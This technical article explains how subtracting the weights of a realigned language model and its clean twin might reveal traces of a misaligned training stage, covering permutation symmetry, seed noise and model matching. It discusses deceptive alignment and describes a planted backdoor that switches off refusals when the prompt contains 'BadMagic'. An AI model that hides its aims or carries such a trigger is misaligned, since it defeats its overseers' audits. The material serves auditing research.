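# Subtracting the weights of twin models: shared branch points, permutation symmetry and linear mode connectivity

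## What a weight difference between two models measures

A weight difference is the result of subtracting one neural network's weights from another's, entry by entry. Researchers use it to study what a stretch of training changed inside a model, as part of model diffing, the comparison of related models' internals. One proposed safety use is to check whether a language model that picked up bad behaviour, and was then trained back to good behaviour, retains anything from the bad stage. Testing the model's answers may not settle this. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) judge in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) and similar measures are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model's good behaviour hides different aims. The training data may not help an outsider either, because fine-tuning datasets are often private or too large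 to work through, as Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*. The weights can still be compared in both cases.

The comparison starts with two copies of a *checkpoint*, a model's weights as saved at one moment of training. One copy, the *realigned model*, goes through a misaligned stage and then a corrective stage that restores good behaviour. The misaligned stage might be training on narrow harmful data that leaves the model behaving badly in general (*emergent misalignment*). The other copy, the *clean twin*, goes through only the corrective stage. The last checkpoint the two have in common is their *branch point*, or parent. Ideally, subtracting the twin's weights from the realigned model's removes everything the two share and leaves a residue of the misaligned stage.

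### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A language model's weights are numbers arranged in a fixed set of matrices. Most of the models discussed here have a billion or more weights. Training adjusts them in small steps to lower the *loss*, a measure of how badly the model predicts its training text. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specific dataset.

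Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a vector. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to it and leaves the rest in place, and researchers call the running total the *residual stream*. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, write the last step of layer $\ell$ as

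$$h_\ell = h'_\ell + W_\ell\, m_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Here $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the layer's attention step, which brings in information from other tokens. The vector $m_\ell$ holds one number for each *hidden unit* of the layer, and the matrix $W_\ell$ maps those numbers to a vector that is added to the stream. Column $j$ of $W_\ell$ is the direction that hidden unit $j$ adds to the stream when it is active. The values of the stream and the hidden units are called *activations*. They vary with the input, while the weights are fixed once training ends.

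With $\theta$ for all the weights of a model at once, the weight difference is

$$\Delta\theta = \theta_{\text{real}} - \theta_{\text{twin}},$$

and $\Delta W$ is the part of it that belongs to one matrix. An *activation difference* subtracts the two models' activations on the same input $x$, at the same layer $\ell$ and token $t$:

$$\delta_{\ell,t}(x) = h^{\text{real}}_{\ell,t}(x) - h^{\text{twin}}_{\ell,t}(x).$$

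*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) subtracts a base model's activations from those of its fine-tuned version and projects the result onto the model's vocabulary to see which tokens it promotes. A weight difference, by contrast, requires no input, which helps when nobody knows what input would trigger the bad behaviour.

The two are connected. Consider what the matrix $W$ adds to the stream in each model, and subtract:

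$$W^{\text{real}} m^{\text{real}} - W^{\text{twin}} m^{\text{twin}} = \Delta W\, m^{\text{real}} + W^{\text{twin}}\,(m^{\text{real}} - m^{\text{twin}}).$$

The term with $\Delta W$ comes from the change in this matrix. The other term comes from changes earlier in the computation, which alter how active the hidden units are. Both terms pair the models' hidden units by number, unit 7 with unit 7, which is a problem if units with the same number play different roles in the two models.

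### The parent cancels

One might expect the parent to matter to the sum. Start with the change that training made to each copy and subtract one change from the other:

$$(\theta_{\text{real}} - \theta_{\text{parent}}) - (\theta_{\text{twin}} - \theta_{\text{parent}}) = \theta_{\text{real}} - \theta_{\text{twin}}.$$

The parent's weights cancel when the twin's change from the parent is subtracted from the realigned model's change. For example, if a weight is 0.50 in the parent, 0.58 in the realigned model and 0.53 in the twin, the changes are 0.08 and 0.03. They differ by 0.05, which is also the difference between 0.58 and 0.53. The result would still be 0.05 if the parent's weight were 7 and the other two were unchanged, so an auditor could calculate it without seeing the parent.

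So why must there be one? Nothing in the arithmetic prevents the subtraction of two models that never had a common ancestor, provided that their matrices have the same shapes. Write $P$ for the parent of the realigned model and $Q$ for the parent of the twin, and the sum becomes

$$\theta_{\text{real}} - \theta_{\text{twin}} = (\theta_{\text{real}} - P) - (\theta_{\text{twin}} - Q) + (P - Q).$$

The last term is zero only when $P$ and $Q$ are the same checkpoint. Otherwise it is part of the result, even if no one writes it down.

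Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) encountered this term by accident in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. To check their fine-tuning procedure against a one-billion-parameter model from the research institute Ai2, they followed Ai2's recipe, starting from the base weights named in its documentation. They then measured the distance between their model and Ai2's, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries in the weight difference. The distance was 4,955, while two of their own runs that differed only in random seed were 42.6 apart. Ai2 had actually fine-tuned its model from another branch of the same repository. When Chang and colleagues started again from that branch, the distance to Ai2's model fell to 15.6, less than the 47.9 now between their own two runs. With the wrong parent, the weight difference was more than a hundred times as large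 as a change of seed produces, so nearly all of it must have been $P - Q$.

If both parents are available, one can also subtract $P - Q$, which removes most of the difference between their descendants but leaves a subtler problem. Swapping hidden units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change what the network computes (*permutation symmetry*), so the numbering of the units in a given model is an accident of its training. Unit 7 in a descendant of $P$ may have nothing to do with unit 7 in a descendant of $Q$, so subtracting the change in one from the change in the other gives a number with no clear meaning. A common parent gives both models the same numbering, which determines which of their entries correspond, although no term in the formula shows this.

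### A test that needs no parent

Pedigrees can be wrong, as Ai2's documentation shows, so a check on the models themselves is useful. The usual one is to blend them. Walk along the straight line from one set of weights to the other and measure the loss of each mixture. If unit 7 responds to question marks in one model and to French in the other, a half-and-half unit will do neither job well, and the loss should climb between the endpoints. The *loss barrier* is the height of that climb. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) gives it, for models $A$ and $B$ with loss $\mathcal{L}$, as

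$$\sup_{\alpha \in (0,1)} \Big[ \mathcal{L}\big(\alpha A + (1-\alpha) B\big) - \alpha \mathcal{L}(A) - (1-\alpha)\mathcal{L}(B) \Big],$$

the largest rise above the line that joins the two endpoint losses. The peak typically lies near the midpoint, $\alpha = 0.5$. *Linear mode connectivity* is the absence of such a barrier. The term goes back to Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, who copied image classifiers at various points of their training, finished the copies on differently ordered data, and then interpolated between them. They tracked classification error instead of loss and counted a rise below 2% as no barrier.

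Definitions of the barrier vary slightly. *Model Merging* (2026) and *BUMP* (2026) subtract the average of the endpoint losses, assuming the endpoints are about equal. When they are not, this definition can give a barrier where the loss has no bump. For example, if one model has a loss of 1.0, the other has 1.4, and the loss rises evenly between them, it gives a barrier of 0.2. A realigned model and its clean twin could easily differ in loss on harmful text, so the straight line between the two losses is the better baseline for them.

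The absence of a loss barrier between two models is good evidence that they use compatible coordinates. It doesn't show whether the difference between their weights contains useful information, since a model also has no barrier with an exact copy of itself, where the difference is zero.

### Three parts of one difference

Even between true twins, the misaligned stage is only one of the things that $\Delta\theta$ records. To see the others, imagine two additional runs from the same branch point, both with the realigned model's random seed (the number from which the software derives its chance decisions, such as the order of the training examples). One of them, the control, goes through a stage with the same prompts as the misaligned stage but with decent answers, and then through the corrective stage. The other, $\text{twin}'$, repeats the clean twin's programme. Then

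$$\theta_{\text{real}} - \theta_{\text{twin}} = \underbrace{(\theta_{\text{real}} - \theta_{\text{control}})}_{\text{trace of the misaligned stage}} + \underbrace{(\theta_{\text{control}} - \theta_{\text{twin}'})}_{\text{other differences in data}} + \underbrace{(\theta_{\text{twin}'} - \theta_{\text{twin}})}_{\text{seed noise}}.$$

The sum is exact because the two imagined models cancel, just as the parent did. The labels are idealised because a seed does not fix all the randomness in a training run, so each bracket also contains some noise.

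Petrowitsch and colleagues planted hidden behaviours in a four-billion-parameter model and tried to find them in the weight difference from the base model. One version refused harmful requests unless the prompt contained the word "BadMagic". They trained it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original matrices and trains a small addition to each. Because the trigger turned off refusals, they looked for refusal words such as "sorry" and "illegal" among the tokens that the weight difference pointed to, and their best method ranked one first. But it ranked refusal words just as high for a control model trained to refuse every time on the same prompts, trigger included. The weight difference therefore showed that fine-tuning had affected refusal, but not that a trigger could switch it off. Controls for the three other behaviours, including a habit of bringing up whales, gave no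 such false positives, so the problem does not always arise. Still, a clean twin that skipped the misaligned stage also never saw that stage's prompts or subject matter, so subtracting it cannot separate the harm from the topic.

*Seed noise*, the difference between two runs that differ only in chance factors, does not fully disappear when the seed is fixed. Chang and colleagues repeated one post-training run from the same starting model with the same seeds, and the two results were 1.67 apart, compared with about 3.05 when the last stage of training used a new seed. They attribute this to nondeterminism in the graphics processors, which can add the same numbers in a different order each run. The effect stays small over a short fine-tune but grows much larger over a full pretraining run. In test runs from identical initial weights, nearly all weight matrices already differed by a few parts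 per million after one step. A complete rerun of the pretraining, with the same initial weights and data order, ended at a cosine of 0.110 with the original (1 means the same direction, 0 an unrelated one), while runs with different seeds ended at 0.0004. Two models that start from the same weights may therefore no longer share coordinates after enough training.

Seed noise can change the weights a lot while barely affecting behaviour, but it can also change behaviour that an auditor cares about. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) reports that LoRA additions trained from different seeds are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.026, although they compute almost the same function. Each addition is a product $BA$ of two small matrices, where $A$ starts as a random matrix set by the seed and training barely changes it. If two twins trained this way from one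 branch point started with different $A$ matrices, the difference between their weights would be larger than either one's own update, and most of it would be meaningless. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a small Llama model fine-tuned on one fixed dataset scored either 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness depending on the seed alone.

The remedy is to measure how much models differ when only the seed changes. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) uses such runs as the null for every claimed effect, and reports that their spread was about twice the ±3.4 points of sampling error that its benchmark implied. The same can be done for weights by training several clean twins and subtracting them from one another, which shows what a difference looks like when neither model went through a misaligned stage.

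### Two requirements

A weight difference is evidence about a misaligned stage only if two conditions hold.

- **Shared coordinates.** Each entry of the realigned model's matrices must play the same role as the entry in the same position in the twin. Descent from a common branch point is the ordinary way to get this, and a low loss barrier is a sign of having it.
- **A distinguishable trace.** What the misaligned stage left behind must stand out from seed noise and from the effects of the other differences in training data. Repeated runs give the size of the noise, and controls on matched prompts expose the effects of the data.

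Either condition can fail while the other holds. Two fine-tunes of one checkpoint may be linearly interpolated without a loss barrier and still differ mostly by chance. A misaligned training stage may change the weights substantially, but nobody can locate the change because the only clean model available has its hidden units in a different order.

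## One network written in two orders: permutation and other symmetries

A network small enough to write out in full shows what a different unit order does to a subtraction. It takes two numbers and computes

$$f(x) = 3\,\mathrm{relu}(x_1) + 1\,\mathrm{relu}(2x_2),$$

where relu leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Hidden unit 1 reads $x_1$ with weight 1, and the output counts it three times. Hidden unit 2 reads $x_2$ with weight 2, and the output counts it once. With one row of $W_1$ for each hidden unit and the output weights in $w_2$, the network is

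$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad w_2=(3,\ 1).$$

Now swap the two units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights:

$$W_1'=\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad w_2'=(1,\ 3).$$

The output is still the sum of the same two terms, so the two versions agree on every input. But the weight difference is far from zero:

$$W_1-W_1'=\begin{pmatrix}1&-2\\-1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad w_2-w_2'=(2,\ -2).$$

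The squares of these entries add up to 18. The squares of the network's weights add up to 15, so by this measure the network is closer to a network of zeros than to its copy.

The same thing happens at larger scale. With $\theta$ for the weights in one order and $\theta'$ for the same weights in another,

$$\|\theta-\theta'\|^2 = 2\|\theta\|^2 - 2\,\theta\cdot\theta'.$$

In a wide layer, most units typically have little in common with the units that replace them, so the last term is small and the squared difference is about twice the squared size of the layer. Two unrelated layers of that size would be about as far apart, so we can't distinguish a reordered copy from an unrelated layer by the size of the weight difference.

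Averaging the two versions fails too. Both hidden units of the average have incoming weights (0.5, 1) and outgoing weight 2, so together they compute $4\,\mathrm{relu}(0.5x_1+x_2)$. At the input $(1,-1)$, the original gives 3 and the average gives 0. If the original's outputs are correct, both versions have zero loss but their average does not, so there is a loss barrier on the straight line between two networks that compute the same function.

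Suppose next that fine-tuning changes the weight 2 to 2.1. If the fine-tuned network keeps the original order, subtracting the original leaves a single entry of 0.1 and zeros everywhere else. If someone hands over the fine-tuned network in the swapped order, the subtraction gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}-1&2.1\\1&-2\end{pmatrix},\qquad (-2,\ 2).$$

The change of 0.1 is still present as the gap between 2.1 and 2, but it is hard to see among entries of size 1 to 2. Nothing shows that 2.1 is the weight that training changed.

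### How many orders there are

The swap is harmless because relu acts on each hidden unit separately. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, prove the general case in one line. Let $P$ be a permutation matrix, which reorders the entries of a vector, and let $\phi$ be any function that acts on each entry separately. Then

$$W_2P^\top\phi(PW_1x)=W_2P^\top P\,\phi(W_1x)=W_2\,\phi(W_1x).$$

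The units in a layer of $h$ units can be put in $h!$ orders. For ten units that is 3,628,800, and for 1,024 units, a small layer by the standards of language models, the number has 2,640 digits. Each layer has its own order, so the counts multiply across layers. Matching algorithms therefore have to find a good order without trying them all.

Rescaling a unit can also change the small network's weights without changing its function. Since $\mathrm{relu}(2x_2)=2\,\mathrm{relu}(x_2)$, we can move the factor of 2 from unit 2's incoming weight to its outgoing weight. The rows become (1,0) and (0,1), and the output weights become (3,2). The squared difference from the original is now 2, which an auditor could more easily mistake for the effect of training than the difference of 18 from reordering.

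### The symmetries of a transformer

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, alternate attention steps with feed-forward steps, which contain the hidden units. Many changes to their weights cancel exactly. The table follows the formulas in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) and *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026). In the table, $P$ is a permutation matrix, $S$ is a diagonal matrix with no zeros on its diagonal, $M$ and $N$ are any invertible matrices, and $G$ is a rotation or reflection.

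| Part of the model | Change that leaves the function intact | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward units | $W_1\to PW_1$, $b_1\to Pb_1$, $W_2\to W_2P^\top$ | Gated layers need the same $P$ for both incoming matrices |
| Scale of gated units | $W_{\text{up}}\to SW_{\text{up}}$, $W_{\text{down}}\to W_{\text{down}}S^{-1}$ | The gate matrix must stay as it is |
| Attention heads | Any reordering in which each head keeps its own matrices | Heads with shared keys and values must stay together |
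| Queries and keys of a head | $W_Q\to MW_Q$, $W_K\to M^{-\top}W_K$ | Rotary position encoding |
| Values and outputs of a head | $W_V\to NW_V$, $W_O\to W_ON^{-1}$ | Heads with shared values need the same $N$ |
| Residual stream | $W\to WG^\top$ for matrices that read from it, $W\to GW$ for those that write to it | Learned normalisation gains |

Gated feed-forward layers, which Llama-style models use, compute $W_{\text{down}}\big(\phi(W_{\text{gate}}x)\odot W_{\text{up}}x\big)$, where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each hidden unit has a row in both $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ and a column in $W_{\text{down}}$. *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) points out that both rows and the column have to move together when the units are reordered. The up branch has no nonlinearity, so multiplying a unit's up weights by any nonzero number and dividing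 its down weights by the same number also leaves the layer's output unchanged. If the number is negative, the sign of the unit's activation flips.

An attention layer consists of several heads that work side by side, and it adds up their outputs, so their order doesn't matter. Within a head, token $m$ scores its interest in token $n$ by comparing a query with a key:

$$(W_Qx_m)^\top(W_Kx_n)=x_m^\top W_Q^\top W_K\,x_n.$$

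Only the product $W_Q^\top W_K$ affects the attention score, so the score stays the same if one doubles $W_Q$ and halves $W_K$, or applies any invertible matrix $M$ to the queries and undoes it in the keys. Likewise, only the product $W_OW_V$ determines what a head copies from one token to another. *GaugeQuant* (2026) notes that heads that share one set of keys and values must also share one rotation of the values, which leaves fewer ways to change the weights without changing the output.

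Rotary position encoding is a common way to tell a model how far apart two tokens are. It inserts a matrix between the query and key weights, so that the score becomes

$$x_m^\top W_Q^\top R(n-m)\,W_K\,x_n.$$

The matrix $R$ rotates each pair of coordinates in the head by an angle proportional to the distance between the tokens, at a different rate for each pair. Because $R$ sits between $M$ and its inverse, they cancel only if $M$ commutes with $R$. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, show that this leaves one rotation and one scaling for each pair of coordinates. In a head with 128 dimensions, the number of free parameters drops from 16,384 to 128. $R$ does not restrict the reordering of heads or the symmetry of the value-output pair. Sinusoidal encoding, an older method that adds a position vector to the input, restricts none of the attention symmetries.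 Tran and colleagues also prove that, outside a negligible set of weights, two attention layers that compute the same function differ only by these symmetries.

Rotating the residual stream involves every layer at once, because they all read from and write to the same vector. A normalisation step rescales this vector before a layer reads it. In many recent models this step is RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries. A rotation leaves the root mean square unchanged, so $\mathrm{RMSNorm}(Gx)=G\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)$, and the next matrix can undo the rotation.

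Trained models, however, also multiply each coordinate by a learned *gain* after normalising. Rotating two coordinates with gains 1 and 2 by 45 degrees would require replacing the gains with a matrix that has 1.5 on its diagonal and 0.5, up to sign, off it, which no list of gains can express. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, shows that when every pair of coordinates has different gains in at least one normalisation step, only reorderings and sign flips remain, giving $2^d\,d!$ symmetries for a stream of width $d$. He inspected the stored gains of five public models and found that every pair met this condition. LayerNorm, which, unlike RMSNorm, also subtracts the mean, allows reorderings and a flip of all signs at once, but no individual flips.

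The restriction depends on how one stores the weights. One can multiply the gains into the matrices that follow, set the gains to 1, and rotate freely again. This changes the numbers an auditor subtracts but not the function.

Sweeney also tested reordered copies of real models. Random reorderings of the permitted kind changed the raw output scores of seven models by at most 0.000128, which is rounding error. Flipping individual signs in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, changed its scores by 105.8. He then took a low-rank update that had given a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model 94.5% accuracy on a classification task, and moved it to a reordered copy of the model. The copy scored 94.4% when the update was reordered and sign-flipped to match it, but 52.3%, no better than the model without the update, when the update was only reordered.

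### Why a shared checkpoint keeps the order

Bürgin and colleagues describe gradient training as *equivariant* under reordering, which means that reordering the hidden units before training on the same data produces the same final network with its units reordered in the same way. In an ordinary layer, the initial weights therefore determine which unit takes which role. Two models that start from the same trained checkpoint begin with those roles already in place.

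The models could end up with their units in different orders only if units in one of them gradually exchanged roles. *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles* (2019) describes one way this could happen. The incoming weights of two units move towards each other until they coincide. The outgoing weights then become equal, and the units separate again with their numbers exchanged. In the toy network, the meeting point has two identical units where the function needs two different ones, which raises the loss, as the average of the two versions showed. If the route starts at a minimum of the loss, it must cross a *saddle point*, where the loss is flat but falls in some directions and rises in others. The loss has to increase on the way to this point, but training steps mostly reduce it.

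This makes an exchange unlikely but doesn't rule it out. A large network may have idle units, whose outgoing weights are zero. An idle unit's incoming weights could change to match another unit's, and the other unit's outgoing weights could then move gradually to the idle unit, without changing the function at any point. But this transfer wouldn't lower the loss. The argument is weaker early in pretraining, because units don't yet have settled roles and small differences might lead to different ones.

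For fine-tuned language models, the evidence supports the argument. Sweeney compared models derived from the same base, including the general, mathematical and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and a model trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Between 96.2% and 100% of the residual coordinates kept the positions they inherited from the base.

Twin models can drift apart through rotations and rescalings more easily than through a reordering of their units. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that continuous symmetries trace out curves of constant loss. A model can move along such a curve in tiny steps without meeting a barrier. The gradient has no component along the curve, but noise and the per-weight step sizes of common optimisers can still cause drift. Twins with the same unit order might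 therefore differ by a slight rescaling of $W_V$ that $W_O$ undoes. Subtracting the products $W_OW_V$ instead of the separate matrices removes this part of the difference.

Rescaling can also alter later training. Multiplying a gated unit's up weights by $c$ and dividing its down weights by $c$ shrinks the gradient of the up weights by a factor of $c$ and increases that of the down weights by the same factor, as *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) explains. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) tested the effect in a 48-layer model with 63.3 million weights. With a training method that corrects for the rescaling, the rescaled model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, came close to the unscaled model's 28.48. With standard training, it was 34.78 points higher than with the corrected method. The test used a deliberate rescaling and one run per setting, so it doesn't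 show how large the effect would be in ordinary fine-tuning. Still, a clean twin should start from the branch point's weights exactly as saved. A converted copy, such as one with its gains multiplied into the next matrices, computes the same function but may respond differently to the same training.

### Quantities that do not depend on the coordinates

Comparing two models' outputs, or anything computed from them, such as the loss, gives the same result whatever the order of the units. So does comparing their attention scores, because every permitted change to the queries and keys preserves those scores.

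For activations there are *representational similarity scores*. Researchers run the same inputs through two models and compare how each model arranges those inputs relative to one another. A common score is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the two models' activations, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, and subtract the mean from each column. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

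where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If the second model is a reordered or rotated copy, then $Y=XG$, the matrix $G$ drops out of all three norms, and the score is exactly 1. The toy network and its swapped copy therefore get a perfect score, although the squared difference between their weights is 18.

How much a score ignores varies. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, sort common quantities by the changes of coordinates that they survive:

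| Quantity | Reordering or rotation | Uniform rescaling | Any invertible linear change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distances between a model's activations | same | changes | changes |
| Cosines, nearest neighbours, linear CKA | same | same | changes |
| Canonical correlations, rank | same | same | same |

Canonical correlation analysis looks for the weighted sums of units in each model that correlate best with each other. Its score stays the same under any invertible linear change to either model's units, so it can fail to distinguish models that differ. If a layer has at least as many units as there are test inputs, no score with this property can distinguish two models whose activation matrices have full rank. For a residual stream of width 4,096, the comparison therefore requires more than 4,096 inputs.

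The effect of a symmetry on cosines also depends on where in the model they are measured. Function-preserving changes to a head's queries and keys don't affect cosines in the residual stream, but they do affect cosines between keys, even with rotary encoding. Yao and colleagues give the example of KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding stored tokens according to the cosines between their keys. KeyDiff can discard different tokens for two sets of weights that compute the same function. Yao and colleagues propose instead measuring how much the attention scores would change if one key replaced another, which is the same for both sets of weights.

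None of these quantities can replace a weight difference. For the toy network with 2.1 in place of 2, CKA would be slightly below 1 on most sets of inputs, but it would not show which weight had changed. Yao and colleagues also point out that two models can arrange one set of inputs identically and differ on others, so a high score on ordinary text is no evidence about a trigger that the text doesn't contain.

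## Separately trained models matched after the fact

An auditor may have a realigned model but no clean twin, because nobody kept a copy of the branch point. The auditor may still have a clean model with the same architecture that was trained from different random weights, so its hidden units are in a different order. *Matching* means finding the reordering or rotation that puts two models in common coordinates. If matching worked well enough, the auditor could match the clean model to the realigned one and then subtract their weights.

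### The permutation conjecture and Git Re-Basin

Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, conjectured that the order of the hidden units accounts for the loss barriers between separately trained networks. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, restated the conjecture as the claim that, if networks $A$ and $B$ are wide enough, some permutation $\pi$ very probably makes the loss barrier between $A$ and $\pi(B)$ small. If the conjecture holds, different training runs would reach much the same solution, with the hidden units in a different order.

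*Git Re-Basin* (2022) gave three algorithms for finding such a permutation. One pairs units whose activations agree on shared data, and another adjusts the permutation to lower the loss of the blended model. The third, *weight matching*, needs no data. It assumes that two units with similar incoming and outgoing weights probably do similar work, and it proceeds layer by layer:

1. Pick a layer and hold the order of the neighbouring layers fixed.
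2. Score every unit of $A$ against every unit of $B$ by adding the dot product of their incoming weights to the dot product of their outgoing weights.
3. Find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score, which standard algorithms can do exactly.
4. Reorder $B$'s units accordingly, go to another layer, and continue until no order changes.

The result may not be the best overall, because finding the best orders for all layers at once is NP-hard (no known algorithm solves this problem quickly in general). Reordering doesn't change the norm of the weights, so the pairing with the highest score also gives the smallest distance between $A$ and $\pi(B)$.

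For the toy network and its swapped copy from the previous section, the scores are

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&10\\5&3\end{pmatrix},$$

with a row for each unit of the original and a column for each unit of the copy. Pairing units with the same number scores 6, and pairing each unit with its true counterpart scores 15. The squared distance falls from 18 to $15+15-2\cdot 15=0$. If fine-tuning has changed the copy's weight of 2 to 2.1, the 5 becomes 5.2, the correct pairing still wins, and the subtraction leaves only the change of 0.1. Weight matching can therefore rescue a comparison when one model is a fine-tuned copy whose units someone has shuffled.

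Separately trained networks are harder to match, because their units may have no exact counterparts. *Git Re-Basin* removed the barrier between wide ResNets, a type of image classifier, but not between narrow ones. According to Ito and colleagues, a standard ResNet-20 had to be 32 times as wide before permutations lowered the barrier enough on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images. In *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, Zhan, Li and Wu found in a theoretical analysis of two-layer networks that the barrier left after permutation falls, rises and falls again as width grows, a pattern called double descent.

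### Matching transformers

Transformers have more symmetries than a reordering of units, and Theus and colleagues extended weight matching to use them. They first look for a single rotation or reflection $G$ of the residual stream. If $R_A$ and $R_B$ collect the matrices that read from or write to the stream in each model, $G$ minimises

$$\|R_A-R_BG\|_F^2,$$

which has an exact solution. They then pair attention heads by comparing the query-key and value-output products, which do not depend on the coordinates inside a head, and pair feed-forward units as *Git Re-Basin* does. Since these choices affect one another, they repeat the cycle several times.

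Weight matching doesn't use the loss. *Learned matching* starts from the transformation that weight matching finds, blends $A$ with the transformed $B$ in roughly equal parts, and adjusts the transformation by gradient descent to reduce the blend's loss on training data. As long as the transformation is an exact symmetry, the transformed $B$ computes the same function as $B$ throughout.

Theus and colleagues measured a barrier of 1.69 without matching, 0.36 with weight matching and 0.00 with learned matching for small vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10. For two six-layer GPT-2-style language models, the barriers were 4.35, 1.57 and 0.41. Learned matching hardly changed the pairs of units and heads found by weight matching, and its gains came from small corrections to the rotation of the residual stream.

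In June 2026, Li and Shen extended the method to models with billions of weights. Their *dual learned matching* transforms both models instead of holding one fixed. They keep the pairings from weight matching and learn a rotation and a scale for each residual stream, and changes of coordinates inside each attention head. At each step they blend the two transformed models in a random ratio, measure the loss on a batch of WikiText (a collection of Wikipedia articles), and update both transformations. Learning the transformations took roughly a day on four graphics processors for models of about seven billion weights.

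Most of Li and Shen's language models come from Pythia, a public series with two versions of each size, one trained on a dataset called the Pile and the other on the Pile with duplicates removed. The table gives the loss barriers on WikiText, with a dash where they report no value.

| Pair of models | No matching | Weight matching | Learned matching | Dual learned matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
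| Pythia 14M | 9.89 | 8.17 | 1.26 | 0.86 |
| Pythia 70M | 5.90 | – | – | 0.06 |
| Pythia 160M | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Pythia 410M | 4.99 | 5.65 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| Pythia 1B | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 5.91 | – | – | 0.19 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 3.74 | – | – | 0.18 |
| OLMo 7B | 8.10 | – | – | 1.53 |

The barrier of 6.28 for the unmatched 160M models means the worst blend has more than 500 times the perplexity of the originals. After dual matching, the worst blend has a perplexity of 82, compared with 71 and 65 for the originals. Li and Shen call this barrier near-zero. Barriers are similarly small for models with billions of weights, except for OLMo, a model family from Ai2. In ViT-L, a large vision transformer, accuracy on the ImageNet benchmark after matching stays above 69% along the whole path between models that score 86% and 83%. Without matching, it drops below 0.1%.

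Weight matching on its own left the barrier for Pythia almost unchanged, and slightly raised it at 410M and 1B. Dual matching uses the same pairing of hidden units, and Li and Shen found that none of the pairings changed when they were allowed to change during learning. The low barriers under dual matching therefore come from rotations and rescalings, and give little independent evidence that the paired units are true counterparts.

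The low barriers also hold only for the text on which Li and Shen measured them. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the two original 1B models score about 84%, while the dual-matched blend scores 64%. On the easier science questions in ARC, accuracy falls from 57% to 37%. Li and Shen attribute this partly to the limited data they used to learn the transformations.

### Wide networks that need no matching

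Ito and colleagues found that very wide networks can have almost no barrier without matching. They averaged separately trained image classifiers at 16 or 32 times the usual width. The averaged ResNet-20 lost 2.7 percentage points of accuracy without matching and 5.1 points with weight matching. Accuracy stayed high even when they shuffled the units at random before averaging. The loss barrier approaches zero only after rescaling the averaged network's output scores, because averaging shrinks them.

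Their explanation is that each network uses few of its units, and the units that are active in one are mostly idle in the other. Imagine networks with two layers of weights and 100 hidden units, where $A$ uses only units 1 to 50 and $B$ only units 51 to 100. Averaging halves the incoming and outgoing weights of every active unit, so the result computes

$$\tfrac14 f_A(x)+\tfrac14 f_B(x).$$

The averaged network contains both networks side by side at reduced strength. Apart from scale, it gives the same output as an *ensemble*, which runs two models separately and averages their answers.

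Subtracting these networks gives $A$'s weights in the first 50 units and the negative of $B$'s weights in the rest, so nothing cancels even if both networks learned the same features. A low barrier is therefore weaker evidence of shared coordinates than it first seems. An auditor can detect this case by computing the cosine between the two sets of weights, which is zero in the example but close to 1 for two light fine-tunes of one checkpoint.

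The tests used small image datasets and strong weight decay, a training penalty on large weights that leaves many units idle. When Ito and colleagues weakened the penalty, large barriers returned for the ResNets and for VGG-11, another image classifier. The Pythia language models, at least, are not in this regime, because their barriers are large without matching.

### Why a low barrier is not enough for subtraction

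To average two models, one needs only a blend that works. To read their difference, an auditor needs shared coordinates and a distinguishable trace.

The most basic problem is how much difference remains after matching. If two models have weights of equal size and a cosine of $c$ after matching, the distance between them is $\sqrt{2(1-c)}$ times the size of either one. Raising the cosine from near zero, which is typical of unrelated models, to 0.5 would reduce the distance by only 29%. Chang and colleagues accidentally used the wrong parent, which put two models about 116 times as far apart as a change of seed did. If two unrelated models started that far apart, matching would have to raise their cosine to about 0.99993 to reduce the distance to the level of seed noise. Learned matching minimises only the loss of the blend, not the distance between the models.

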